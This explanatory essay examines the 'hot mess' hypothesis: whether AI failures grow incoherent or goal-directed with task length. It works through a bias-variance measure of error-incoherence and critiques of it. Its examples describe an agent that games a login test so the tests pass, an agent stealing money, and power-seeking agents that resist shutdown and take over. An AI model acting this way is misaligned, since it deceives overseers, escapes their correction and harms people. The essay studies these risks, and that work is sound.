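# Whether AI failures become more incoherent or more goal-directed as tasks lengthen

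## Two ways an AI can fail, and why the difference matters

An AI system that fails at a long task may have steadily pursued a goal its makers never wanted, or it may have acted without any stable goal. AI safety researchers disagree about which kind of failure will be more common as systems grow more capable and take on longer tasks. The answer affects how likely it is that an AI with the wrong goal will take power from humans.

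Suppose a company gives an old software project to an AI agent, a program that reads files, writes code and runs commands without a person approving each step. A few dozen of the project's automated tests fail, one of them because the login page lets in users who leave the password field empty. Fixing everything would take a skilled programmer several hours. The company wants to know how far it can trust the agent, so it runs the same job twenty times, each time starting from the same copy of the code.

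The agent could cheat in all twenty attempts. Each time, it would stop repairing the login page and add a line of code that rejects only the test's dummy user. Anyone who looked only at the test results would record twenty successes, but the page would still admit anyone else who left the field empty. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that an agent scores well on the measure people use to train or grade it without doing what they meant the measure to reward.

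An agent could also fail twenty times in ways that have little in common. In one attempt it might rewrite a database module that worked. In another it might repair the login page, then undo the repair three hours later while chasing a different bug. In a third it might install and remove the same two versions of a library until its budget runs out. Milder cases turn up in ordinary use. One is described in *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, a post on LessWrong, a forum whose members have long discussed AI risk. A coding model received a clear description of a feature but, late in the session, began to build something that did not solve the problem. The post attributes this to the original request losing influence as other text accumulates. That is so far a guess, but researchers could test it by repeating the request just before the decision that went wrong.

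In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ask whether the failures of capable models look more like systematic pursuit of goals that nobody intended or like "nonsensical actions that do not further any goal". The title comes from the hot mess hypothesis, co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's conjecture that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

The two kinds of failure need different remedies. If the failures are scattered, another attempt may well succeed, and the company can tell that something is wrong because the results conflict. An agent that cheats every time will produce the same cheat on another attempt, so comparing results won't reveal the problem. The company then has to change the tests, or the developer has to change the training.

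### Models, agents and runs

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers set those numbers. In pre-training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers to improve the model's predictions on an enormous body of text. In post-training, developers refine the model with further examples of the work they want and with reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. For mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the output and supply the reward, but a faulty check can reward the wrong thing.

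None of this guarantees that a model has goals. Hägele and colleagues point out that a model trained only to predict text is not an optimizer, meaning a system whose actions reliably push towards some objective. Developers have to train it to act like one and to pursue the objective they want. It is unclear which of these two results of training will be more robust. If only the first holds, the model competently pursues the wrong objective, and if only the second holds, it has roughly the right objective but can't pursue it consistently.

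A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A system without the extra reasoning answered "sugar cube" and defended the answer line by line. A reasoning system tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them with the clues and settled on a coffee bean. The length of a model's reasoning means the amount of this intermediate text, which can run to many pages on hard problems.

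An agent is a language model that acts through tools in a loop. In the login example, ordinary software runs the model's output as a command, adds the result to the text so far and feeds it all back to the model, which produces the next command. Engineers call this software a scaffold or harness. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic, notes that a test of an agent always tests the model and the harness together. It also warns that mistakes can spread and compound over many turns, since each action alters the files that later actions depend on.

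A run, also called a sample, trial or trajectory, is one attempt at a task from start to finish. Two runs with identical instructions can differ because the software usually draws each token at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities, rather than always taking the most likely one. The random draws depend on a starting number called a seed, and Hägele and colleagues use a different seed for each run. A small early difference can grow large because each word the model produces becomes part of the text from which it computes the rest. The effect is stronger for agents. If an agent opens the login code first in one run and the database first in another, it will soon be working with different files and different errors in each.

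Some of the variation comes from the computing setup rather than the model. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, differed by 6 percentage points between the most and least generous allotments of computing resources. Researchers therefore have to hold the setup fixed if they want to attribute variation to the model.

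Scatter also makes single results unreliable. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75% of its attempts at a task will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. The success rate also doesn't show whether the other 25% of attempts all contain the same cheat or each contain a different mistake.

### From a wrong goal to a catastrophe

The concern about catastrophe rests on an argument that many writers have set out in slightly different forms. In outline it runs as follows.

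1. Developers build highly capable agents that plan ahead, because such agents can do valuable work.
2. Training leaves some of these agents with an aim that differs from what the developers wanted, and nobody notices in time.
3. Such an agent keeps pursuing its aim through a long series of actions and in changing circumstances.
4. Power helps with almost any aim, so the agent gathers resources and influence and tries to prevent people from switching it off.
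5. People try to stop it, and it is capable enough to defeat them.

Philosophers call the idea in step 4 instrumental convergence. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, explains it with the examples of fetching coffee and making paperclips. An agent can do neither while switched off, so staying on serves both aims. Money, information and open options are also useful for many different aims. An agent also has reason to protect its aim, because one that wants more paperclips will get fewer if somebody rewrites it to want something else. None of this requires the agent to be malicious or to want power for its own sake.

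The argument that this leads to catastrophe needs further premises, which Tarsney sets out separately. One is that high intelligence does not by itself bring good goals. Another is that developers will find it hard to be confident, before releasing an agent, that they have given it the right goals. A third is that a superhuman agent pursuing power would be disastrous for humanity, whether because of the means it uses, its success in taking power, or what it does with that power afterwards.

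Critics have attacked step 4 as well. Tarsney reports that the philosopher Dmitri Gallow accepts that some goals are convergent but doubts that power is one of them, and that David Thorstad finds the mathematical theorems on power-seeking too weak to support fears of catastrophe. Tarsney himself concludes that the idea contains at least some truth but may predict less than its defenders hope, because an observer who knows nothing about an agent's final goals often cannot tell which option gives it more power. The prediction is firmer when an agent has a real chance of near-absolute power.

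Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out the argument in six premises and assigns probabilities to them. He estimated a roughly 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, and in May 2022 raised the figure to more than 10%. Power-seeking worries him more than other malfunctions because a power-seeking agent would work against the people trying to contain it. A plane crash or a nuclear meltdown does terrible damage, and contamination is hard to clean up, but the damage is passive. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, restrict their review to power-seeking systems for much the same reason, since a system that resists correction is harder to recover from than one that merely behaves unpredictably.

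Step 3 assumes sustained goal pursuit. The scenario needs systems that, in the words of Hägele and colleagues, "remain coherent optimizers over a long horizon". To take power, an agent would have to get access to computers, conceal what it had done, build up resources and then use them, and most of these actions are useless unless later ones serve the same goal. The agent whose twenty software repairs failed in twenty different ways seems a poor candidate, because it might break into a server and then abandon the goal that the break-in was meant to serve.

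Such an agent could still do great harm. Hägele and colleagues give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and there is a meltdown. They compare such failures to industrial accidents, for which engineers already have remedies such as redundancy, inspections and emergency stops. Those remedies were designed for equipment that does not try to get around them. Researchers disagree about how steady an agent's aims must be before it becomes the more dangerous sort of system.

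### Three things that go by the name of coherence

Much of the argument over the hot mess hypothesis comes from a single word doing several jobs.

Consistency across runs means that separate attempts at the same task end the same way. Hägele and colleagues measure this only for errors, and they call its absence error-incoherence. They originally called it just "incoherence", and the forum post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objected that readers would take the word in its everyday sense. A reply on the team's behalf conceded that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. It listed other notions that the study did not examine, including whether the errors within a single transcript are consistent with one another.

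Coherence within a run means that the steps of one attempt serve a single aim from beginning to end. Step 3 of the catastrophe argument depends most directly on this property, because a single long run could be enough to do the damage. To judge it, a researcher has to follow the agent's steps, since the final result may not help much.

A system is consistent across contexts if it has the same aims in different kinds of situation. An agent might cheat on tests in every programming job yet report its failures honestly whenever somebody asks it to summarise documents. The essay *notes on the hot mess theory of ai misalignment* observes that language models can act as different characters, some more goal-directed than others, depending on the prompt. Carlsmith's definition of an agent that plans does not require this kind of consistency, because it allows objectives to change with circumstances.

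A system can have one of these properties without the others. An agent might settle on an aim early in each run and pursue it consistently, but choose a different aim each time. In one repair of the software project it sacrifices everything for speed, in the next it removes every external library, and in another it gets the tests to pass by any means it can find. Each transcript would read like the work of a determined optimizer, but across runs the agent would look like a hot mess. A researcher who saw only the final test results could not distinguish this agent from one that had no aims.

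Whether such an agent could exist for long is debatable. One commenter on the forum post suspects that a model that draws an objective at random and then pursues it would be unstable. To stick to the objective, the model must carry information about it forward, and if it loses much of that information, it may draw a different objective the next day and end up acting incoherently. This objection has some force for systems with poor memory, but less for an agent that writes its plan into a file at the start and rereads it every hour, which is a common way to organise long software jobs.

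The reverse case, consistent failure without a goal, is easier to construct. A broken program that prints the same wrong answer for every input is consistent across runs but pursues no goal, and the forum post makes the same point about a rock. A less trivial example would be an agent whose harness deletes old text after a fixed number of steps. If the deleted text includes the original request, the agent may lose track of its task at the same point in every run and fail the same way each time, without pursuing a wrong goal.

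### The question in two parts

Part of the question is whether inconsistency grows with task length. Length can mean the amount of text a model writes before it answers, the number of actions an agent takes, or the hours the task would take a person, and a trend in one may not hold for the others. Longer tasks also tend to be harder, so difficulty may explain part of any apparent effect of length.

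The other part is whether a larger or better-trained model's remaining failures on the same task are more or less inconsistent. *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives reasons to care about the most capable systems in particular. People use them more and give them wider powers with less supervision, and they would be better able to escape control or acquire power if they tried. Redwood also expects serious misalignment itself to become more likely in them. Harmless, inconsistent failures in weak models would therefore be little reassurance if stronger models consistently pursued wrong aims.

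In practice the two parts are hard to separate, because people give longer tasks to more capable models. A new model might be steadier than its predecessor on every task that both can attempt, yet produce more scattered failures in daily use because its users now leave it to work for a day instead of ten minutes. Neither part concerns how often a system fails. A model that makes half as many errors as its predecessor has improved, but the remaining errors could all be accidents or all come from one persistent wrong aim.

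## The 2023 survey that ranked minds by intelligence and coherence

The hot mess hypothesis began with a blog post that Sohl-Dickstein, then a research scientist at Google, published in March 2023. He was responding to the argument that a superintelligent machine, one far more intelligent than any person, would bring disaster if its goal were even slightly wrong. He thought this argument relied on the seldom-stated assumption that the machine would also be supercoherent, which he defined as behaving much more coherently than any human or human institution.

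Some of the people Sohl-Dickstein was criticising thought he had misdescribed their views. In the LessWrong discussion of his post, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, one commenter expected AIs to be about as much of a hot mess as humans, at least at first. The commenter also complained that Sohl-Dickstein had called a claim an assumption when others had defended it at length.

Sohl-Dickstein proposed the counter-hypothesis that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He based this partly on observations of people and language models. People are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, yet they pursue conflicting goals and sabotage themselves. When the language models of the time did something unexpected, they were almost never following some other clear goal, and small changes in prompt wording or the random seed could change their behavior.

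He also argued more generally that complex systems are harder to control than simple ones. A thermostat takes one reading and can switch the heating on or off, so little has to go right for all its behaviour to serve one purpose. A person chooses among thousands of possible actions every day, and nearly all the ways of combining them serve no single purpose. Sohl-Dickstein therefore expected that as a system grew more intelligent, and so more complex, it would become harder for it to act only for one goal. He did not think training would automatically solve the problem. People use models in situations where the training objective no longer applies, and reinforcement learning often has no fixed objective, because the algorithm learns from out-of-date data and from several models that change together.

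This reasoning shows that coherence is unlikely to arise by accident, but it applies less to systems that developers deliberately try to make coherent. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* quotes the model Claude Opus 4.5, which responded to a later version of the argument by saying that systems that produce grammatical English are also vanishingly rare among all possible systems, but training produces them anyway. A commenter in the 2023 discussion argued that an incoherent AI would struggle to compete in the marketplace, and possibly in training as well. Sohl-Dickstein wanted to test empirically whether complexity or training has the stronger effect.

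### How the survey worked

Neither intelligence nor coherence has an accepted measure that applies to crows, companies and computer programs alike, so Sohl-Dickstein collected human judgements. He considered this fair because the argument he was testing uses the same vague concepts. He recruited 14 people he knew who had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. All of them had a PhD or were working towards one.

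Four of them drew up the lists. One listed well-known machine learning models of varying capability, a second non-human organisms, a third well-known people of varying intelligence, and the fourth human institutions such as companies and governments. The 60 entities included ants, sloths, an oak tree, the US Congress, the language model GPT-3 and the Go-playing program AlphaGo.

Five raters then sorted all 60 by intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein told them to consider capability and to ignore, as far as they could, how effectively an entity used its intelligence. Six other people sorted the same 60 by coherence. He put the coherence question to them in three ways, hoping to make it less ambiguous:

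- how well the entity's behaviour can be explained as an attempt to optimize "a single fixed utility function", a rule that gives every outcome a number according to how much the entity wants it;
- how well the behaviour fits a coherent and self-consistent set of goals;
- how far the entity is from being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior".

He took several precautions against bias. He did not tell the participants his hypothesis, and he used their lists so that he could not pick convenient examples. Each rater received the entities in a random order and judged either intelligence or coherence, but not both, so nobody was thinking about how the two might be related. He also promised to keep the ranked people anonymous so that raters would be frank, although he disclosed that Elon Musk was among them.

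The participant who named the people also included fictional characters, which Sohl-Dickstein said before any sorting began that he would analyse separately. The raters treated these characters inconsistently. Some placed them among real people, while others gave them the lowest possible intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein left them out of the results.

### What the raters reported

Sohl-Dickstein averaged each entity's position across the raters and plotted intelligence against coherence. Within each category (living creatures, organisations and machine learning models), the entities that one group of raters considered smarter tended to be those that the other group considered less coherent.

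At the same judged intelligence, raters considered machine learning models far less coherent than living creatures. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that evolution might explain this, since it preserves extra intelligence only in animals that use it. But he was cautious about comparing categories, because at least one rater had ranked every organisation above every individual human in intelligence only because organisations are made of humans and the rater saw no other way to compare them.

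A commenter in the LessWrong discussion found more oddities of this kind in the raw data. For example, only two of the five intelligence raters put GPT-3 above the oak tree. The commenter also objected that the plots for single categories re-rank the entities within each category, although the raters had sorted all 60 together. That seems a minor problem, because re-ranking preserves each rater's order within a category.

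The same commenter looked at the data for humans alone, which Sohl-Dickstein had not plotted separately, and saw little support for the hypothesis. This deserves some weight because people are easier to compare with one another than with trees. But the test is weak because the participant who listed the people was uncomfortable naming anyone widely seen as stupid. The list therefore runs only from median to high intelligence, and a narrow range can hide a real relation.

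The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein wrote that this "should make us suspicious of exactly what we are measuring". He noted that the error bars on the average rankings were still small compared with the trend. Random disagreement would normally weaken a relation between two rankings, so it probably did not create this one. Several of the six coherence raters must have been responding to something that goes with low judged intelligence, but the error bars cannot show whether it was coherence.

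### Whether the rankings measure coherence

For institutions, how the list came about may be enough to explain the result. *Clarifying the causes of consistent and inconsistent findings in genetics* describes a university that admits students who are good at academic work, sport, or both. An admitted student who is bad at academic work must therefore be good at sport, so the two abilities are negatively correlated among admitted students even if they are unrelated among applicants.

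One commenter in the LessWrong discussion thought the institutions showed the same effect. People asked to list institutions name the ones they have heard of, and an organisation can become well known by employing clever people or by pursuing one goal relentlessly. Organisations that do neither rarely come to mind. The lists of people and models could have the same problem, since Sohl-Dickstein asked for well-known examples of both. The commenter did not think this explained the results for organisms, and it is hard to see how it could, because oak trees and ants are not well known for being coherent.

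Another possible explanation for the trend among organisms is that simple things are easy to describe as if they wanted something. Another commenter pointed out that a ball rolling downhill can be described as an agent that minimises its potential energy. Sohl-Dickstein's own diagram of intelligence and coherence places a thermostat in the corner for unintelligent but supercoherent machines, ahead of any human in coherence. Yet a thermostat appears to pursue a goal only in the narrow conditions it was designed for. The commenter who had raised the selection problem for institutions imagined an oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water. The tree will not pull the lever when it is dry, as a thirsty rat might learn to do, but it seems more coherent because its behaviour is simpler to describe.

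The phrase about a utility function makes this confusion more likely. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, recounts the observation that any behaviour maximises some utility function. Even a creature twitching on the ground maximises a function that scores exactly those twitches highest. Taken literally, the question therefore does not distinguish between entities. Raters had to add a standard of their own, and a natural one is how short and simple the utility function would be. By that standard, simple organisms will rank as more coherent than complicated ones whether or not they are better at pursuing goals.

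More intelligent agents may also look less coherent than they are. They have more options, so their mistakes look like incoherence. In an example from the LessWrong discussion, a person who runs the heating with a window open seems muddled, while a thermostat in the same room just seems limited. Smart agents also have more ways to reach a goal, which makes them harder to predict. Sohl-Dickstein raised a similar possibility, that crows may be as coherent as sea anemones but people understand less of what crows do.

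The three phrasings of the survey's question do not all describe the same property. A commenter under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argued that the phrasings about utility functions and goals suggest an agent that wants one fairly specific thing, while the phrasing about self-undermining behaviour suggests an agent whose parts work against one another. A hospital that treats patients, trains doctors and runs drug trials has no single aim, but these activities may support one another well. An ant that follows a misplaced scent trail may walk in circles, which fits a simple rule but is self-defeating. Raters who thought mainly about single goals would rank the ant as more coherent than the hospital, while those who thought mainly about self-sabotage might do the reverse. This could account for much of the disagreement about coherence.

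The raters may still have noticed something real. Another commenter under the same post accepted most of their judgements and gave Google as an example. The company is far more capable than when it had fewer than ten employees, but its parts are probably less well coordinated, which is a plausible result of growth. That does not mean Google pursues its main goals less effectively than it did then, and the catastrophe argument is about how effectively goals are pursued.

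### Sohl-Dickstein's caveats and the survey's second life

Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and its results suggestive, because they came from the subjective judgements of a small group with similar backgrounds. He also warned that an agent could become both less coherent and more effective if its raw capability grew quickly enough.

The trend might also stop holding at some level of intelligence. A sufficiently intelligent system might examine its own behaviour and make itself more coherent, which is perhaps what people do when they found an organisation with a mission. If researchers ever saw intelligence and coherence rising together, he wrote, they should take it as a warning that the more frightening kind of misalignment had become more likely. He thought incoherence would be obvious at every stage of development, whereas a supercoherent system with a slightly wrong goal might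 seem cooperative until it turned on people. Researchers could use this warning sign only if they could measure coherence reliably, and six raters who disagree about what coherence means probably could not detect it.

He suggested several improvements. Researchers could deliberately vary the definition of coherence to see whether the trend holds. They could also recruit more people and ask them to make simple comparisons, such as whether an ostrich or an ant is smarter. Better still, they could replace opinions with measurements. They could use a model's size or the computing power used to train it as a proxy for intelligence, and assess its coherence by how much its performance changes with the random seed or small changes to the task. To assess the coherence of an animal or a company, they could estimate how much of a scarce resource, such as time or money, goes to activities that do not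 serve survival, reproduction or the company's mission.

The 2026 paper took up the idea of measuring models, but it also reused the survey. Hägele and colleagues recruited no new raters. They present the old rankings in the same figure as their experiments on larger models, and say that the results had already appeared on a blog. They also turned the coherence ranking upside down and labelled it "error-incoherence", their name elsewhere in the paper for the share of a model's error that varies between runs. Sohl-Dickstein had not asked anyone about errors or repeated attempts, so the label suggests a closer link with the experiments than exists. (The paper also counts 15 participants. There were 14, because the person who listed the organisms also rated intelligence.)

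*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* calls it "unserious" to report the survey as a separate line of evidence. The complaint is fair because the figure adds nothing to what the same eleven raters reported in 2023. The survey is better treated as the source of the hypothesis than as a test of it.

In a footnote to the 2023 post, Sohl-Dickstein proposed that an AI's behaviour has a bias, a consistent departure from what people want, and a variance, which makes it unpredictable. Bias dominates in the usual story about misaligned superintelligence, while the hot mess hypothesis predicts that variance will. This idea made a better test possible, because researchers can estimate both by giving a model the same task many times instead of relying on people's judgments of coherence.

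## How error is split into bias and variance

To split error into bias and variance, Hägele and colleagues run one trained model on the same task about 30 times and average the outcomes. The distance from the target to that average gives the bias, and the spread of the outcomes around the average gives the variance. Error-incoherence is the variance's share of the total error. They interpret a value of 0 as wholly systematic error and 1 as wholly random error, though the second interpretation needs some care.

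A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high has bias but no variance. If it instead read two kilos too high on half of all mornings and two too low on the rest, its average would be right, so all of its error would come from variance.

Statisticians have long used this split for a different purpose. They imagine training a model many times, for instance with the data in a different order each time, and ask how much the resulting models disagree. For numerical predictions the classical formula is

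$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \sigma^2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is noise in the data that no model could predict. Hägele and colleagues keep the trained model fixed, so the chance they study is the chance in running it. They also set $\sigma^2$ to zero, which amounts to assuming that the answer key contains no mistakes.

Studying only one trained copy of a model changes what counts as bias. Suppose an accident of training gives that copy a strange belief that other, separately trained copies lack. The classical calculation would count the belief toward variance because it differs from copy to copy, but here it counts toward bias because the one copy under study repeats it in every run. This approach suits a question about deployed AI, since a company usually trains a model once and then runs it millions of times.

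The prompt sometimes changes between runs. For multiple-choice exams, the team wrote ten versions of the prompt, each with different example questions, and ran each version three times. A model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt can still show variance if its answer depends on which examples it sees. For coding tasks and questions about a model's own attitudes, the team ran the same task 30 times.

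The researchers tested whether 30 runs were enough by collecting 100 answers per question from o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and recalculating the results from random samples of those answers. The averages over the whole exam stabilized after about 30 runs. The values for single questions did not necessarily stabilize, because rare answers keep appearing as more runs are added.

### A worked example with four options

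For a multiple-choice question, write each answer as a list of four numbers, one for each option. If A is correct, the target is $y = (1,0,0,0)$, and a run that answers B gives $f = (0,1,0,0)$. Let $f_r$ be the answer in run $r$, and let $\bar f$ be the average over all $R$ runs. The error is the Brier score, a standard measure for grading forecasts, and it splits like this:

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r}\lVert y-f_r\rVert^2}_{\text{error}} \;=\; \underbrace{\lVert y-\bar f\rVert^2}_{\text{bias}^2} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r}\lVert \bar f-f_r\rVert^2}_{\text{variance}}$$

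The double bars mean squaring the difference for each option and adding up the four results. The split leaves no remainder because deviations from an average always sum to zero.

Suppose the correct answer to a four-option question is A, and a model answers A in two runs out of ten and B in the other eight. Each wrong answer has a squared error of 2 (1 for missing A and 1 for choosing B), so the average error is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. The average answer is (0.2, 0.8, 0, 0). The squared bias is its squared distance from the target, 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28. The variance is the remaining 0.32, and error-incoherence is 0.32 / 1.6 = 0.20.

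Now suppose the model answers A twice, B three times, C three times and D twice. It is wrong just as often, so the error is again 1.6. But the average answer is (0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2), so the bias squared falls to 0.86 and the variance rises to 0.74. Error-incoherence is about 0.46. Here the measure distinguishes a model that repeats the same wrong answer from one that gives several different wrong answers, as its designers intended.

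For a whole exam, the sums come before the division:

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}$$

Averaging each question's ratio would not work, because the ratio is undefined (zero divided by zero) for any question the model always gets right.

The answer format also affects error-incoherence. Hägele and colleagues gave the strongest models a version of the exam in which they had to state a probability for each option, so that they could express doubt. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 to the four options, with 0.5 on the correct one. If it must pick a letter and does so in those proportions across runs, the bias squared is 0.34, the variance is 0.66 and error-incoherence is 0.66. If it instead states those four probabilities in every run, the bias squared is still 0.34, but the variance and error-incoherence are both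 zero, even though the model's doubt is the same. The team found the same overall pattern with both formats, so the format does not explain their trends, but it can change the level of error-incoherence a great deal.

### How the ratio depends on the error rate

The simplest case has one tempting wrong answer, which the model gives in a share $p$ of its runs. The error is then $2p$, the bias squared is $2p^2$ and the variance is $2p(1-p)$. Dividing gives

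$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{2p(1-p)}{2p} = 1-p.$$

For a single question with one competing answer, the ratio therefore depends only on how often the model is wrong. A model that gives the wrong answer in 80% of runs scores 0.20. If better training cuts that to 40%, it scores 0.60, even though the wrong answer is the same. This is a counterexample to Hägele and colleagues' claim that using a ratio "disentangles error type and error rate".

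The most awkward consequence concerns rare failures. Take an agent that does its job properly in 99 runs out of 100 and in the remaining run carries out a careful plan to steal money. If a grader records only whether the job ended properly, $p$ is 0.01 and error-incoherence is 0.99. The measure gives the same value to an agent that trips over a typing mistake once in a hundred runs. (Thirty runs would probably miss the theft altogether. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 26%.)

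A model that picks among four options with equal probability scores only 0.50. It is wrong in three quarters of its runs, and its bias squared and variance are both 0.75. Its average answer is far from the target, and the formula counts that distance as bias even though the guesses are random. A model that answers with single letters can get close to 1 by rarely being wrong, but it can never reach exactly 1, because its average answer matches the target only if it makes no errors.

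For an exam with many questions, each with one competing wrong answer, the ratio becomes

$$\frac{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}{\sum_i p_i}.$$

Models with very different error patterns can get the same score. Suppose a model always gives the same wrong answer to ten questions and answers a hundred others wrongly in one run out of ten. The sum of the $p_i$ is 20 and the sum of the $p_i(1-p_i)$ is 9, so the score is 9/20 = 0.45. A model that answers every question wrongly in 55% of its runs also scores 0.45. Only the first model has a fixed set of errors that a developer could study.

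The formula also shows that the variance share can fall as a model makes more mistakes, so the reported rise in error-incoherence with longer reasoning is a real finding about how errors are distributed. A commenter under *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* argued that the finding is trivial because models naturally make more mistakes on more complex tasks, and the variance share must therefore grow unless deliberate misbehaviour grows too. That argument counts every mistake as variance, but a mistake that recurs in every run is bias, whatever caused it. When a model becomes more prone to one particular mistake, $1-p$ goes down.

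### The logarithmic form and the unit-test form

Most of the paper's graphs for multiple-choice exams use a different error, the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. It punishes confident mistakes severely. The matching split uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(a\,\|\,b)=\sum_c a[c]\log(a[c]/b[c])$, a measure of how badly the probabilities $b$ stand in for the probabilities $a$:

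$$\underbrace{-\frac{1}{R}\sum_r \sum_c y[c]\log f_r[c]}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(y\,\|\,g)}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{R}\sum_r D_{\mathrm{KL}}(g\,\|\,f_r)}_{\text{variance}}$$

Here $g$ is a geometric average, calculated by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities for each option, exponentiating the results and rescaling them to add up to 1. Since the logarithm of zero is infinite, the team first adds $10^{-12}$ to every probability. A wrong single-letter answer then has a loss $L$ of about 27.6, the natural logarithm of $10^{12}$.

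With single-letter answers and one competing wrong answer, this form acts almost like a majority vote. The average logarithm is $-pL$ for the right answer and $-(1-p)L$ for the wrong one. Because $L$ is large, $g$ puts nearly all its probability on whichever answer is more common. If $p$ is below one half, that is the right answer, so the bias is close to zero and error-incoherence is about 1. If $p$ is above one half, the bias is about $(2p-1)L$ and the variance about $(1-p)L$, out of a total error of $pL$, so error-incoherence is about $(1-p)/p$.

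| Answers over many runs (A is correct) | Share wrong | Squared-error form | Kullback-Leibler form |
|---|---|---|---|
| always B | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| A 20%, B 80% | 80% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| A 20%, B 30%, C 30%, D 20% | 80% | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| each option 25% | 75% | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| A 60%, B 40% | 40% | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| A 99%, B 1% | 1% | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The Kullback-Leibler form is closer to the intuition that random guessing is incoherent. But it assigns nearly the maximum incoherence to a model that gives the same wrong answer in 40% of its runs, which most people would call a systematic weakness. The effect is milder when models state probabilities instead of letters, unless they give the right answer a probability at or near zero. Hägele and colleagues found that incoherence rises with reasoning length under both forms, so the direction of the trend doesn't depend on the choice, but a single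 value such as 0.8 means little without knowing which form produced it.

The paper also considers an error measure that counts each answer as right or wrong. The bias is 1 if the most common answer is wrong and 0 otherwise, and the variance is the share of runs that give a different answer from the most common one. Suppose the correct answer is A, and a model answers A in two runs and B in eight. The bias is 1 and the variance is 0.2, but the error is 0.8, because the runs that differ from the most common answer are correct and their share has to be subtracted. When the most common answer is right, the variance has to be added instead. Bias and variance therefore can't be summed separately over an exam, and the paper reports no error-incoherence for this measure.

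For coding tasks, the target is that every automated test passes. Let $y_{r,j}$ be 1 if test $j$ passes after run $r$ and 0 if it fails, and let $\bar y_j$ be the share of runs in which it passes. For a task with $T$ tests,

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{RT}\sum_r\sum_j (1-y_{r,j})^2}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_j (1-\bar y_j)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{RT}\sum_r\sum_j (y_{r,j}-\bar y_j)^2}_{\text{variance}}.$$

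If a test fails in a fraction $p$ of runs, its error is $p$, its squared bias is $p^2$ and its variance is $p(1-p)$, so the ratio of variance to error is again $1-p$.

This version discards most of what an agent did. Two runs that break a login page in different ways look identical if the same tests fail afterwards. If an agent hits the limit of 250 messages or one hour, the team scores the run as though the agent had changed nothing, so unfinished attempts with little in common also look alike. Both effects make scattered failures seem more consistent than they were. The agent that games the login test in all twenty attempts passes every test, so its error is zero and its cheating shows up as neither bias nor variance.

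Hägele and colleagues have a place for such cases in their theory. They divide the bias in two:

$$\text{bias} = \text{bias}_{\text{mesa}} + \text{bias}_{\text{spec}}$$

The "mesa" part is how far the model's behaviour departs, on average, from the objective it was trained on. The "spec" part, goal misspecification, is how far that objective departs from what its designers intended. The experiments can't separate the two, but the authors believe misspecification played no meaningful role in their tasks. They worry that it would account for most of the error in very capable models trained on badly chosen objectives, as the variance and the mesa part shrink towards zero.

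### Objections to the measure

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its error-incoherence, the share of its error that comes from variance, is above 0.99. The post argues that this is no reason to conclude that the model won't coherently pursue goals against people's interests. Multiplying both bias and variance by a hundred wouldn't change that share, so it can't be used to distinguish an excellent model from a poor one.

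The authors intended this, because they wanted to know what errors look like, and how often errors occur can be reported separately. Sohl-Dickstein also replied that the imagined model would be much better to have, because any goal it pursued without being trained to would not be consistent "across instances, or across time". The data can support the claim about instances, meaning separate runs, but not the claim about time, because the formula uses only the final outcome of each run. In the one run out of a hundred where the thief appears, it could pursue its goal consistently from the first step to the last. Sohl-Dickstein pointed to the rise of error-incoherence with longer sequences, but that trend also comes from comparing how separate runs end.

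Sohl-Dickstein agreed with the post that a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as coherent. He said the measure is undefined for the rock until someone specifies a training objective and a way to compare the rock's outcomes with ideal ones. A commenter thought such examples were weak because the paper is about highly capable systems.

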